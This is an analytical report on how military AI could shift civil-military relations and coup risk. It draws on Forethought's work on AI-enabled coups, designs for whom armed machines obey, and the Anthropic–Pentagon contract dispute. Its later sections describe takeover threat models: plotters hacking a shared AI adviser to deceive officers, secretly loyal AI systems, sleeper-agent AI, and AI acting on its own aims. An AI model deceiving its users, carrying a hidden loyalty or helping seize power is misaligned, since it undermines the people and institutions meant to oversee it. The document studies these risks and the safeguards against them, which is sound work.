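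Pilots lost some of their standing because of drones, but the Air Force gained people and missions. The National Interest's *What?* reports that keeping one Predator patrol going took 186 people: 59 to launch, land and repair the aircraft near the war zone, 45 to fly them from the United States, and 82 to study and pass on the video. Within a few years the Air Force went from needing a few hundred drone operators, analysts and maintainers to needing tens of thousands.

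AI may create fewer posts, because it can do much of what those 82 people did. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the main targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. An exercise is easier than a war, so the reduction in wartime staff would probably be smaller. But even a much smaller reduction would remove staff posts in which officers build their careers.

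Some ranks would lose more than others. In *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations* (War on the Rocks), Risa Brooks imagines the commander of a group of warships telling an AI system to "protect the carrier". Such an order would bypass the subordinate commanders who now coordinate the defence. According to Naunihal Singh, officers at about that level lead many coups. AI could therefore give them a new grievance but also reduce their control over troops, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

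Money is moving towards AI and autonomous systems. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management network. The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved a bill that could create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. The command would give some officers a career interest in these machines and a budget to defend. A country's total military spending could rise while its infantry or fighter units lose funding. Studies that relate coups to total spending, like Gabriel Leon's, would not detect the resulting grievances.

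Brooks expects those who lose out from military AI to resist through shirking or political campaigns. She cites General Matthew Ridgway, who campaigned in the 1950s against President Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear weapons because he feared it would end the army's exclusive role in war. In a country like the United States, such resistance is more plausible than a coup. Even the deep cuts to Russia's army in the 1990s did not lead to a coup.

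Protecting jobs and status is only one influence on what a service buys. A 2025 book by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald explains America's uncrewed weapons partly by service identity, the Vietnam War and the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to the Hoover Institution. Coventry (2026), reviewing the book in *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, says two beliefs also shape purchases. One is that the first country to adopt a revolutionary technology wins, and the other is that the public will not tolerate casualties.

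### Relying on the machine's advice

When software proposes targets and drafts plans, part of the expertise that Samuel Huntington saw as a basis of the military profession passes to the software and the engineers who build it. Officers still have to recognise when the software is wrong.

Two exercises at the US Army War College suggest that this can be difficult. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a war game about the Pacific that officers on a staff course played on 18 July 2025. One team had Donovan, an AI assistant from Scale AI that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The organisers discouraged its use at first. Once they allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan for a plan, which looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed the flaw thirty minutes into play, but one member still deferred to Donovan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox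 and Metcalf report that this reliance delayed corrections and nearly made the team lose the game.

In the other exercise, on 1 July, trainee strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers had mentioned Taiwan, and Donovan's answers didn't mention it either. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models can't reason about unprecedented situations. One exercise is too little evidence for such a broad claim, especially as the students missed Taiwan too. The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they could depart from its advice.

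Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence "anecdotal and experiential". People often stick to the first plan they see, whoever wrote it, and the Pacific game can't show whether Donovan made this worse. A better test would give some teams the same flawed plan from a human colleague. GPT-4o is also an old model. Newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but officers who rarely find mistakes may stop looking for them.

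The war on Iran shows how much can depend on these checks. On 28 February 2026 an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary American military assessment found that intelligence maps still did not show the building as a school, and that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. Both accounts could be true, since people may have failed to update the maps and then failed to check the targets the software produced from them.

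Faster targeting leaves less time for checking. By the White House's figures, American forces struck a target about every four minutes for 38 days. This rate does not show how long each review took, because many officers work at once. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

Officers may also defer because it is safer for their careers. Echevarria (2020), in *The New Unequal Dialogue*, expects armies to censure some commanders for rejecting official analysis and others for failing to see when they should have rejected it. Suppose an officer who follows bad machine advice suffers a penalty of 2, because he can blame the software, while one who overrules good advice suffers a penalty of 10. If m is the chance that the advice is wrong, he should overrule it only when

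m × 2 > (1 − m) × 10,

which means that he must be more than 83 per cent sure the machine is wrong. If the army punished both mistakes equally, 50 per cent would be enough. Training officers to be sceptical will achieve little if their superiors punish only one kind of mistake.

Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, wants commanders to bear full responsibility for their AI agents, since an agent "has no career to end". China's army takes a similar position in public. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) found 45 articles in the army's official newspaper in 2018, and 153 in 2025, stating that human commanders have the final say over AI. Articles linking AI to command also roughly tripled, so the increase mostly matched the growth in coverage of the subject. These articles show official policy, but not what officers believe or do.

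We can only guess whether habits formed in war would affect how an officer behaves in a political crisis. Colonel Kim Moon-sang asked what the helicopters in Seoul were for, but an officer used to approving recommendations in seconds might not ask. Software that takes over routine work could instead give officers more time to ask such questions.

### AI as a way to supervise officers

AI could make it easier for civilians to catch officers who shirk. Software that officers use to plan and order operations can record what it showed them, what it recommended and what they chose. Nichols proposes that experimental AI units preserve their orders, the tasks given to AI agents and every human intervention, and that the Pentagon report on the experiments to Congress. AI can also search records that nobody has time to read. One Pentagon tool covers more than 50,000 policy documents, and the Chief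 Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office says the tool often cuts months of research to hours.

Closer monitoring would not deter officers who expected no punishment, and it can make an army worse at fighting. According to Small Wars Journal, Chinese command systems let Beijing see what officers in the field see, which encourages superiors to micromanage and discourages officers from acting on their own. Older coup-proofing methods can weaken armies in a similar way.

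China's experience also suggests that AI monitoring may be better at locating tanks than at judging whether their commanders are loyal. President Xi Jinping has removed five of the six men he appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, the military's top body. Lim thinks Xi hopes that AI can make up for commanders he has purged or doesn't trust. But officers who have watched their superiors disappear have good reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and AI systems that use their reports will reproduce the exaggerations. New disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows that false reporting happens. Systems that rely on satellites and other sensors are less affected.

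Even that could help against a coup, since plotters usually have to move troops before anyone has authorised the move. A ruler might also use AI to search officers' messages for signs of a plot, as political officers in communist armies listened for them. Like those officers, software that only monitors would probably be little help once a coup had begun. The ruler would also depend on whoever ran the software. A security chief who knew which officers it had flagged could protect his friends or accuse his rivals.

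### AI as an advantage over civilians

AI could also make officers harder to supervise. Brooks argues in the War on the Rocks article that civilians will struggle to question advice based on systems they don't understand, and may suspect officers of hiding behind the technology to get the policy they want. This would give officers new ways to shirk. Instead of padding a troop estimate himself, an officer could choose the assumptions behind a model and present its output as neutral.

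Echevarria thinks military advice will become more persuasive because AI analysis will make it more accurate. In 2003 General Eric Shinseki told senators that stabilising Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers, and the Pentagon's civilian leaders dismissed this as "wildly off the mark". His estimate would have been harder to dismiss if he had cited a system with a record of good predictions. Echevarria fears that civilians would keep the legal right to decide but no longer dare to use it. Brooks considers the opposite reaction, that civilians would ignore advice no one can explain to them.

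Which of them is right may depend on whether civilians can check the system's record. Echevarria compares such a system to the analysis that West Point's football team uses to choose its plays. A team tries many plays a season and soon learns which ones worked, but a president may decide only once or twice in a war whether to send 40,000 more troops, and never sees what would have happened otherwise. AI can build a reliable record of predicting when engines will fail, but it can hardly build one for advice on strategy, where civilian judgement matters most.

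Pentagon officials have boasted of using GenAI.mil to write reports that Congress requires (Hale 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Faster drafting could let Congress ask for more information. But officials could also submit fluent reports that none of them has thought about carefully, and legislators would learn less from them than from earlier reports.

Civilians could buy their own analysis, as Echevarria suggests, but this would give contractors more influence over both them and the army. If the army and its overseers rely on the same company's software, they may share its errors and mistake their agreement for evidence that they are right. The contractor also knows things about its product that neither customer can easily verify. CSIS's description of Maven relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents, so to check it, a legislator would need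 cooperation from Palantir or the Pentagon.

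## Would replacing soldiers with machines make it easier to seize or keep power?

Officers who use AI to pick targets or draft plans still need soldiers to carry out their orders. If machines did the soldiers' work too, a general or a president might need far fewer people to take power, and far fewer could stop him. The argument runs as follows:

1. Seizing or keeping power has always required many people's cooperation.
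2. Those people can refuse, and sometimes they do.
3. Machines could do much of their work.
4. A takeover would therefore need fewer willing people, and fewer people could block it.

The history of coups and uprisings supports the claims about human soldiers. Tunisia's President Ben Ali fell when his army would not save him, and in Seoul in 2024 some officers and soldiers held back. But a coup may need very few active participants. Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, published a detailed version of the argument in 2025. That paper, *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives examples. Sixty soldiers removed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and only ten carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. Both coups succeeded because the rest of the army did not stop them. Machines could change both how many people must act and how many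 must stand aside.

### From keeping power to seizing it

In 2016, Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, applied an early version of the argument to dictators in a post on Duck of Minerva. She started from a theory by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues that a leader stays in power by rewarding a *winning coalition*, the people whose support he needs. She argued that a ruler who could automate repression would no longer have to pay large numbers of police and militiamen, and could frighten the rest of his coalition instead of rewarding it. Roff imagined autonomous weapons linked to systems that track people's movements, faces and social media.

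One objection is that rulers need bureaucrats, who expect something in return. Roff replied that every police state so far has relied on people who can take bribes or change their minds, so we can't infer from history how a state without them would fare. Another objection is that people eventually rise up against constant terror. She answered that some rulers might survive anyway, depending on their money, foreign aid and technology. Her replies make automated repression conceivable but don't show that it is likely.

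A Forethought paper by Davidson and others applies the argument to seizing power as well as keeping it, and to democracies as well as dictatorships. Soldiers, civil servants and workers have some power over a leader because he needs their labour. They would lose that power if he could replace them with AI systems loyal only to him. Davidson and his co-authors expect military competition to encourage such replacement. In one of their scenarios, an army facing a powerful rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The president, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers are in a hurry, so they train the robots to follow both the law and the president without settling which takes priority.

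The report also claims that a few people may gain exclusive access to the strongest AI systems. Only a handful of organisations develop such systems, and once AI can do AI research, the leading developer could pull far ahead of the others. Its chief executive, or a group of senior officials, could then keep the best systems to themselves and cite security as the reason. They could use them to design weapons without engineers who might alert the public, to hack into the army's machines, or to find legal loopholes. (A separate danger is secret loyalty, in which developers build a hidden disposition to serve one person into systems that others use.)

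*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how whoever controls an AI system far more capable than any human could overturn the political or military authority above them in a "snap coup". A country that wins an international race to build such a system might therefore become less stable at home.

Exclusive access could also help plotters win over human soldiers. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack into it and make it tell them all at once that the coup has broad support in the army and has already succeeded. The adviser serves the same purpose as a captured radio station in Naunihal Singh's theory of coups. But unlike with a radio broadcast, an officer who gets private advice can't be sure that his colleagues have received the same message. The deception would work best if officers knew that they were all consulting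 the same system and had no quick way to check its claims.

### What the argument assumes

Forethought considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion, hacking and other skills useful for taking power. This AI can also control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought estimates that companies could run millions or even billions of copies by 2030 if such AI needed no more computation than a human brain. It acknowledges that these capabilities are "far beyond" what existed in April 2025, but adds that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years.

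Armed forces in 2026 mostly use AI for analysis and planning, and people still do most of the commanding and fighting. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) said that machine learning was already letting autonomous weapons replace soldiers in many battlefield roles. But a machine can take over one role without being able to do everything a soldier does. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI, told 80,000 Hours that he expects autonomy in weapons to grow step by step, as it has in cars, where carmakers added cruise control, lane keeping and automatic braking one at a time. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the American policy on autonomous weapons, worries less about killer drones than about generals who trust their dashboards too much, according to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous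 Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*.

AI hacking is probably closer than robotics to the level of capability the argument requires. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave selected organisations access so that they could strengthen their defences first. Many organisations with different interests could use the model, so this was not exclusive access in Forethought's sense, but a single company decided which organisations they were.

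Plotters may not need robots that can do every job in a coup. Drones that could stop a tank column from leaving its barracks would be valuable long before any robot could search a parliament building for the speaker, because people could do the searching while the drones kept the rest of the army away.

### How many soldiers would plotters still need?

The coordination model, in which a coup succeeds if the share of the force that joins is at least θ, can illustrate the argument. Suppose that machines make up a share m of the force and always obey whoever commands them. The plotters command all the machines, and a share A of the human soldiers joins them. The coup succeeds if

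m + (1 − m) × A ≥ θ.

If the government commands the machines instead, the plotters have only the soldiers who join, so they need

(1 − m) × A ≥ θ.

The table shows the share of human soldiers that plotters need when θ is 0.6.

| Machines' share of the force (m) | Plotters command the machines | Government commands the machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 33% | 100% |
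| 0.5 | 20% | Coup fails even if all join |
| 0.6 | None | Coup fails even if all join |

If a coup needs 60 per cent of the force to succeed, plotters who command the machines need a fifth of the soldiers when machines make up half the force, and none when machines make up 60 per cent. A lawful government gains just as much from keeping command of the machines. If machines under its command make up 40 per cent of the force, a coup would succeed only if every human soldier joined it.

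Soldiers' expectations make the difference larger. Without machines, the coup needs 60 per cent of the soldiers, so a soldier who has no idea how many others will join puts its chance of success at 40 per cent. If the plotters command machines that make up half the force, the coup needs only 20 per cent of the soldiers, and he puts its chance at 80 per cent. If he needs a 75 per cent chance before he joins, like the officer in the earlier example, he would join only if the plotters had the machines.

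Machines should therefore make coups harder for a colonel who doesn't command them and easier for whoever does. This argument is more worrying for self-coups than for ordinary ones, because in a self-coup the government and the plotters are the same people. A president who lawfully commands the machines and wants to close parliament has the advantages of both.

The equation treats a machine as equal to a soldier, although a machine may be much better at guarding a road and useless for running a ministry. It also holds θ fixed, but idle machines would lower θ because they would not defend the government. Davidson pointed out on AXRP that a coup could succeed with a tenth of the machines if the other nine-tenths were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. Programming machines to stay out of politics could therefore help a small group of plotters, much as an army does when it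 decides to stay in barracks.

### The people behind the machines

Keeping a single Predator drone patrol going took more than a hundred people. Even a highly autonomous fleet would need people to repair it, supply it and maintain its communications, and any of them might refuse to help with a coup. The model counts only soldiers who fight, so it understates how many people could still obstruct one.

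In a comment under Roff's essay on Duck of Minerva, a reader replies that riot-control robots might still need remote operators, but there could be fewer of them than there are riot police today. Digital records would show what each operator did, and the operators could work unarmed in a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could watch them. On this view, a ruler can benefit long before he has machines that need no people.

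But concentrating the operators also creates a risk for the ruler. If a few dozen people in one building control the capital's robots, opponents could disable all the robots by capturing the building or winning over the people inside. The ruler could watch each operator more easily, but one operator's refusal to follow orders would also have a larger effect.

Maintenance matters more for keeping power than for seizing it. Many coups are over within hours, and machines already armed and fuelled might keep working that long after the mechanics walk out. Nobody knows how long a largely autonomous force could last without maintenance. A ruler who wants to stay for ten years would need repairs, spare parts and new software, so the people who provide them would have more time to organise and more bargaining power.

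Forethought answers that AI may eventually automate this work too. In its most extreme scenario, a company replaces all its employees and orders its robots to manufacture an army of tiny drones. No worker would be left to report the plan or go on strike. This version of the argument assumes that factories and supply chains can run without people, which is a much bigger assumption than that armed drones will obey orders.

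Companies that supply AI can also object to what a government wants to do with it. ChinaTalk discusses one example, a bitter public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026. A supplier's refusal would matter most before the software is delivered. After that, the company's influence would depend on whether the armed forces could run the software without its help and whether a rival company was willing to step in.

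### Divided control

In the model, one side commands all the machines. Davidson doubts that a company could easily arrange this. He told AXRP that he expects a future military to have hundreds of different AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment. A company's AI might help design many of these systems, but contractors and the military would check the designs, partly because they fear Chinese infiltration. He thinks keeping hidden control over such a complicated force might be impossible.

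Dividing command of the machines can make a coup harder than it would be without machines. Suppose again that machines make up half the force and θ is 0.6, but the plotters command only half of the machines. Those machines are 0.25 of the force, so the plotters need 70 per cent of the human soldiers to supply the other 0.35, compared with 60 per cent if there were no machines. In this model, automation helps plotters only if they command a share of the machines larger than θ.

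Dividing the machines among agencies resembles counterbalancing. But Erica De Bruin found that rival forces resist coups mainly because their members fear what a new government would do to them, and machines have no jobs or pensions to lose. The division therefore protects a government only if the people in charge of each agency have their own reasons to resist. It offers little protection against a president who can lawfully give orders to every agency.

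Forethought replies that separate systems may have the same weaknesses. If one company's AI designed most of an army's machines in a hurry, it may have used the same software in all of them. An attacker with much better hacking tools than anyone else could then disable some machines and take over others, whoever was supposed to command them.

Armed forces would have a strong reason to guard against losing control of automated weapons even if they never thought about coups. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack on an automated army could give the attacker control of its weapons as well as take them from their owner. A foreign enemy would find that very attractive. But defences against foreign hackers may not stop officials at home who already have passwords and the authority to issue updates.

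### Can a ruler trust machines he can't inspect?

A ruler who replaces his guards with machines still faces the guardianship dilemma. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because "machine loyalty" is, in human terms, "no loyalty at all". In the paper's account, people serve a party or a nation because they believe in it and fear punishment if they don't, while AI systems can only simulate these motives.

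A machine can obey without feeling loyal, and a ruler may care only about whether it obeys. But the ruler can't threaten a machine with prison, and can't easily find out how it would behave in a coup or a mass uprising, because such events are rare and no test fully reproduces them.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, put a version of this objection to Davidson. Suppose that the head of an AI company is 95 per cent sure that his system is loyal to him and not pursuing its own goals. He would see a 5 per cent chance that using it to seize power would hand power to the system instead. Someone who already has a comfortable life might not take that risk.

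Davidson replied that a company planning a coup might have private tests that its system could not cheat. An executive might also have already decided that the system was safe enough to sell widely, in which case making it loyal to himself would add little risk. But Davidson conceded that a plotter would probably need to get his AI into the military faster than his competitors did, and that worries about its reliability could hold him back.

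A president who wrongly believed that his machines were loyal could still use them to overthrow the constitution, but he might later lose power to them.

Rulers will also compare machines with the people the machines would replace. In 2023, President Bazoum of Niger was overthrown by his own guard. A leader who expects the same may prefer a machine he doesn't understand to a general he thinks will betray him. Distrust of AI is therefore more likely to restrain a ruler who feels secure than one who expects a coup.

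### Legitimacy and the economy

Force is only part of how dictators stay in power. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reviews research showing that they also strengthen their position through political institutions and use propaganda and censorship to appear legitimate. Surveillance and intimidation make people expect punishment before they have done anything. AI could help with some of this work, but armed machines alone would not do it.

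Civilians can also check a military government by refusing to cooperate. Davidson told AXRP about one in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic government because discontent was so widespread. The soldiers could take the capital, but the country could not function well without everyone else's cooperation. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI would weaken this check, because a ruler could use it to replace people who stopped working.

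Forethought also compares AI revenue to oil revenue. Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on taxing their citizens, so they have less reason to keep them satisfied. A government that got most of its income from taxing AI companies might behave the same way. The comparison is reasonable for accountability but weaker for coups, because resource wealth does not reliably predict them.

These replies assume that AI can run much of an economy. A leader could have enough machines to surround parliament decades before he had enough to replace the country's doctors, farmers and electricians. During that time, a general strike like the one that defeated Wolfgang Kapp in Berlin in 1920 could still force him from power.

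Machines could, however, change how rulers handle protests. Unlike a soldier, a drone has no friends or relatives among the protesters. The comment on Duck of Minerva suggests that robots could also use less lethal force than police officers, since they would not have to protect themselves. A ruler could then clear a square without creating martyrs. Davidson similarly expects that a president with a robot army would send protesters home without shooting most of them, because the president would still want to look legitimate.

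It is uncertain whether machines would make leaders more willing to use force. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a study of armed conflict between states, reports that earlier research suggests uncrewed forces might have some influence but leaves the effect unclear. There is even less evidence about leaders using such forces against their own citizens.

### Democracies and dictatorships

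Davidson thinks the danger of a ruler using AI to entrench himself is greatest in countries that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia. Their leaders have removed most of the checks on their power, so they could more easily insist on AI systems that obey them personally. Replacing soldiers with machines would also protect them from military coups and from troops refusing to put down an uprising.

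Replacing soldiers with machines could remove one of the main protections against a self-coup in democracies where soldiers are reluctant to help with one. It could change less in countries where soldiers already obey the ruler. Davidson told AXRP that an American president who wanted to seize power would get little help from today's soldiers, because they are strongly committed to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. Robots would have no such commitment unless somebody built it in. A president could argue that they should follow the commander-in-chief, as drones do now, and it is not clear that American law would forbid this.

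A dictator whose country can't build advanced weapons would have to buy them, and would then depend on whoever updates and repairs them. Roff expected such governments to get autonomous weapons openly or on the black market. A government that bought them openly would be in a similar position to Niger's ruler, who needed Russian help to survive the mutiny of August 2026. A foreign supplier might be more reliable than the ruler's own officers, but it could also demand concessions or favour a rival.

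The faster either kind of country automates its forces, the less time it will have to prepare. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will "inevitably conclude" that AI systems should replace human operators, because the machines are faster and may be cheaper. The history of drones gives some reason to doubt this. The US Air Force flew drones for decades while pilots kept much of their status. Officers who stand to lose their commands also have a strong reason to argue for keeping people in charge, though a long war could weaken their resistance.

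Automation does not necessarily reduce the number of people who can object. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that AI's effect on government institutions depends on whether it mainly assists human oversight or replaces it. For example, a legislature could use AI to find suspicious troop movements in military records, while the army could use it to replace the officers who would have questioned those movements.

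When AXRP asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup is in the United States, he said 10 per cent and called the figure "very made up". He reasoned roughly that someone would have to attempt something outrageous and then succeed, each with a chance of perhaps 40 per cent. Multiplying those chances gives 16 per cent, and he wondered whether his estimate should be higher, since either a president or a company might try. No coup of this kind has ever happened, so these numbers can't be checked against past cases.

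## Could military AI refuse orders, and whom should it obey?

Colonel Kim Moon-sang delayed the helicopters in Seoul by asking what the flight was for. A president who replaced his soldiers with machines would not face officers like him. Engineers could try to build machines that hold back in the same situation. Whether this would help depends partly on the meaning of "refusal", which people use in three different ways.

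A *technical limit* blocks an action whatever the reason for it. Software that keeps drones out of the airspace over a capital would stop a medical flight as well as an attack. A *legality test* compares an order with a legal rule and rejects the order if they conflict, so it needs both the right rule and the right facts. A system may also depart from an order because it is *acting on its own aims*, which nobody intended its training to produce. Language models can respond in ways that diverge from their trainers' goals, and the risk is higher when they act with little supervision, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's ruling in the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic.

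A drone might stay on the ground because of a built-in limit, because the order failed a legality test, or because the system is acting on its own aims. These can look the same from outside, but engineers can write down a limit or a legality test in advance and check whether it works. A system acting on its own aims might refuse to attack a parliament one day and refuse to defend it the next, so nobody could rely on it as a safeguard.

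### The argument over autonomous refusal

In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, an essay for the University of Southern Denmark's Center for War Studies, Arthur Holland Michel examines systems that reject an instruction because it conflicts with a higher goal. A chatbot does this when it declines to explain how to make mustard gas, and a weapon might do it when an officer orders it to destroy a target with many civilians nearby.

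The case for weapons that can refuse orders is that they could prevent violations of the laws of war. Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they can't refuse an illegal order, which implies that weapons able to refuse would be less objectionable. Holland Michel adds that people who call for failsafe mechanisms or self-destruct features have also endorsed refusal, perhaps without realising it.

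Holland Michel argues against weapons that block unlawful strikes on the grounds that stopping a person from breaking the law is different from enabling him to follow it. An officer whose weapon blocks an unlawful strike has not chosen to obey the law. Holland Michel calls the officer's conduct "some third thing", neither quite compliance nor quite non-compliance. The more closely a weapon's refusals match the law, the less the officer decides for himself, and the harder it becomes to meet the widely accepted standards for using autonomous weapons lawfully.

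He accepts that the practical result might be the same either way. Lawmakers in a besieged parliament would care more about whether the drones stayed away than about whether a general had made a moral choice. His objection has more practical force over the long run, because officers who expect the machine to catch illegal orders may stop looking for them, and any it misses might then go unnoticed. The team in the Army War College's war game similarly deferred to a flawed plan from its AI assistant.

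Holland Michel's example is also easier for a machine to judge than a constitutional crisis would be. A sensor can sometimes count the people near a target, but whether a president may use emergency powers against a legislature depends on votes, court rulings and the wording of a constitution, which even lawyers may dispute.

### Four designs and one order

Suppose machines do most of an army's guard duty, and a president orders his forces to surround the legislature and keep its members out, claiming that an emergency allows it. The outcome would depend on whom the machines' designers had built them to obey.

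| Design | What happens | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the immediate commander | The officer in charge of the machines decides | Any officer planning a coup |
| Obey the lawful chain of command | The machines close the legislature if the order comes through the proper channels | The president, or whoever controls the list of authorised commanders |
| Refuse clearly illegal orders | The machines reject a blunt order but may accept a disguised one | Whoever writes the legality test or supplies its information |
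| Require approval from several authorities | The machines do nothing unless the other authorities agree | Any authority that can block lawful orders |

Machines that obey their immediate commander preserve some of the protection that human officers provide, because the president would have to persuade each officer in charge, and any of them could hold his machines back. But the same officer could turn them on the president, with no soldiers to talk him out of it. General Tchiani needed his guards to cooperate when he overthrew Niger's president in 2023, but he would not have needed them if he had controlled machines like these.

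A design that enforces the chain of command would make a coup like Tchiani's harder, because the president could countermand an officer's orders. It offers little protection against the president if "lawful" means only that the right person gave the order. The machines would also need a record of who holds each post. In Moscow in October 1993, two men claimed to be president of Russia, and the army's leaders had to choose between them. In an automated army, the official who maintains the record might make that choice.

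Machines that refuse clearly illegal orders should reject an order to drag lawmakers out of their chamber. The president could instead tell them to protect the building from terrorists and let nobody in until it was safe. He could also divide the operation so that no machine received an order that looked illegal by itself, with some closing roads and others cutting the power. A machine could ask what an order was for, as Colonel Kim did, but the president's staff could lie to it.

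This design does have an advantage over human soldiers, who may obey an order they want to refuse because they fear that nobody will join them. Machines with the same legality test would all refuse at once, but wording that fooled one would probably fool them all. Whoever writes the test also gains power. A defence ministry could define "illegal" so narrowly that every presidential order passed, or a company could define it so broadly that a government couldn't use force it was entitled to use. Leaving the definition vague wouldn't solve the problem. In Forethought's scenario, robots that have to follow both the law and the president end up carrying out some illegal orders.

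Requiring several approvals protects the legislature best in this case, because its own speaker could be one of the people who have to agree. The cost is that lawful orders may arrive late or never. Suppose that each authority has a 20 per cent chance of approving an unlawful order and a 95 per cent chance of approving a lawful one in time, and that they decide independently. These invented numbers give the following results:

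| Approvals required | Unlawful order goes through | Lawful order goes through in time |
|---|---|---|
| One authority alone | 20% | 95% |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 99.3% |
| All three | 0.8% | 85.7% |

Requiring approval from any two of three authorities protects better against a self-coup than relying on one, and is less likely to leave the army without orders in a lawful case. Requiring all three is much safer against a self-coup, but it would leave the army without orders in about one lawful case in seven. These results depend heavily on the assumption that the three decide independently. If the president's party picks the speaker and the president appoints the judge, three approvals may protect no better than one.

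A government could use different designs for different tasks. Defence against a foreign attack has to be fast, so the ordinary chain of command suits it. Using armed machines around a legislature or court is rare enough to justify requiring several approvals, with a legality test as a backup. Software updates would need the same approvals, or one official could remove the requirement before giving the order. Even then, machines that refuse to close a legislature don't necessarily defend it, and a president with a few hundred loyal police officers might not need the machines to close it.

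### Secret loyalties

All of these designs depend on the machines following the rules their owners think they contain. A system with a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, could pass every legality test in training and then obey that person or group during a coup.

Forethought's paper compares a secretly loyal AI system to a human spy, except that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. Government officials or foreign enemies might create a secret loyalty, but the paper considers AI company leaders the greatest danger, especially once AI has replaced their engineers. A chief executive could then tell his AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would design the one after it, and eventually the company's compromised systems might help build weapons for an army that didn't know they were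 compromised.

Researchers have built small demonstrations of AI "sleeper agents", which hide their true goals until they can act on them. These show that a hidden disposition is possible in principle, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone could carry one through several generations of AI and past an army's own tests. The danger, according to the paper, is that the overseers might be using much weaker technology than the company they were inspecting.

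Under its proposals, developers would write rules against helping with coups into their government contracts and the documents that describe how a model should behave. They would also train AI systems that do research to refuse to insert secret loyalties. Independent teams would try to make the models break these rules, and auditors would examine the models, their training data and their training code. Security measures would have to restrict senior executives as well as outsiders, since an executive might be planning the coup. Developers would also share information and access to their strongest systems with several independent parties.

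Governments would require these measures by law or as a condition of purchase, and legislatures would hire people able to check them. Armies would buy military AI from several suppliers, and no single person would direct enough of it to stage a coup.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could cancel safeguards on his way to seizing power, but argues that nobody could remove all of them alone. Its example is contract terms that a company enforces by technical means, so that a president couldn't simply ignore them. But a company able to stop a president from misusing a system may also be able to stop him from using it properly. The American government and Anthropic have been fighting over a version of this problem since late 2025.

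### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

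That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. Officials told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to an undisputed account in the district court's order, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he threatened to declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard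 to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is indispensable.

Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 4 March Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply chain risk. That same morning a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the draft contract.

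### Who decides what a lawful use is?

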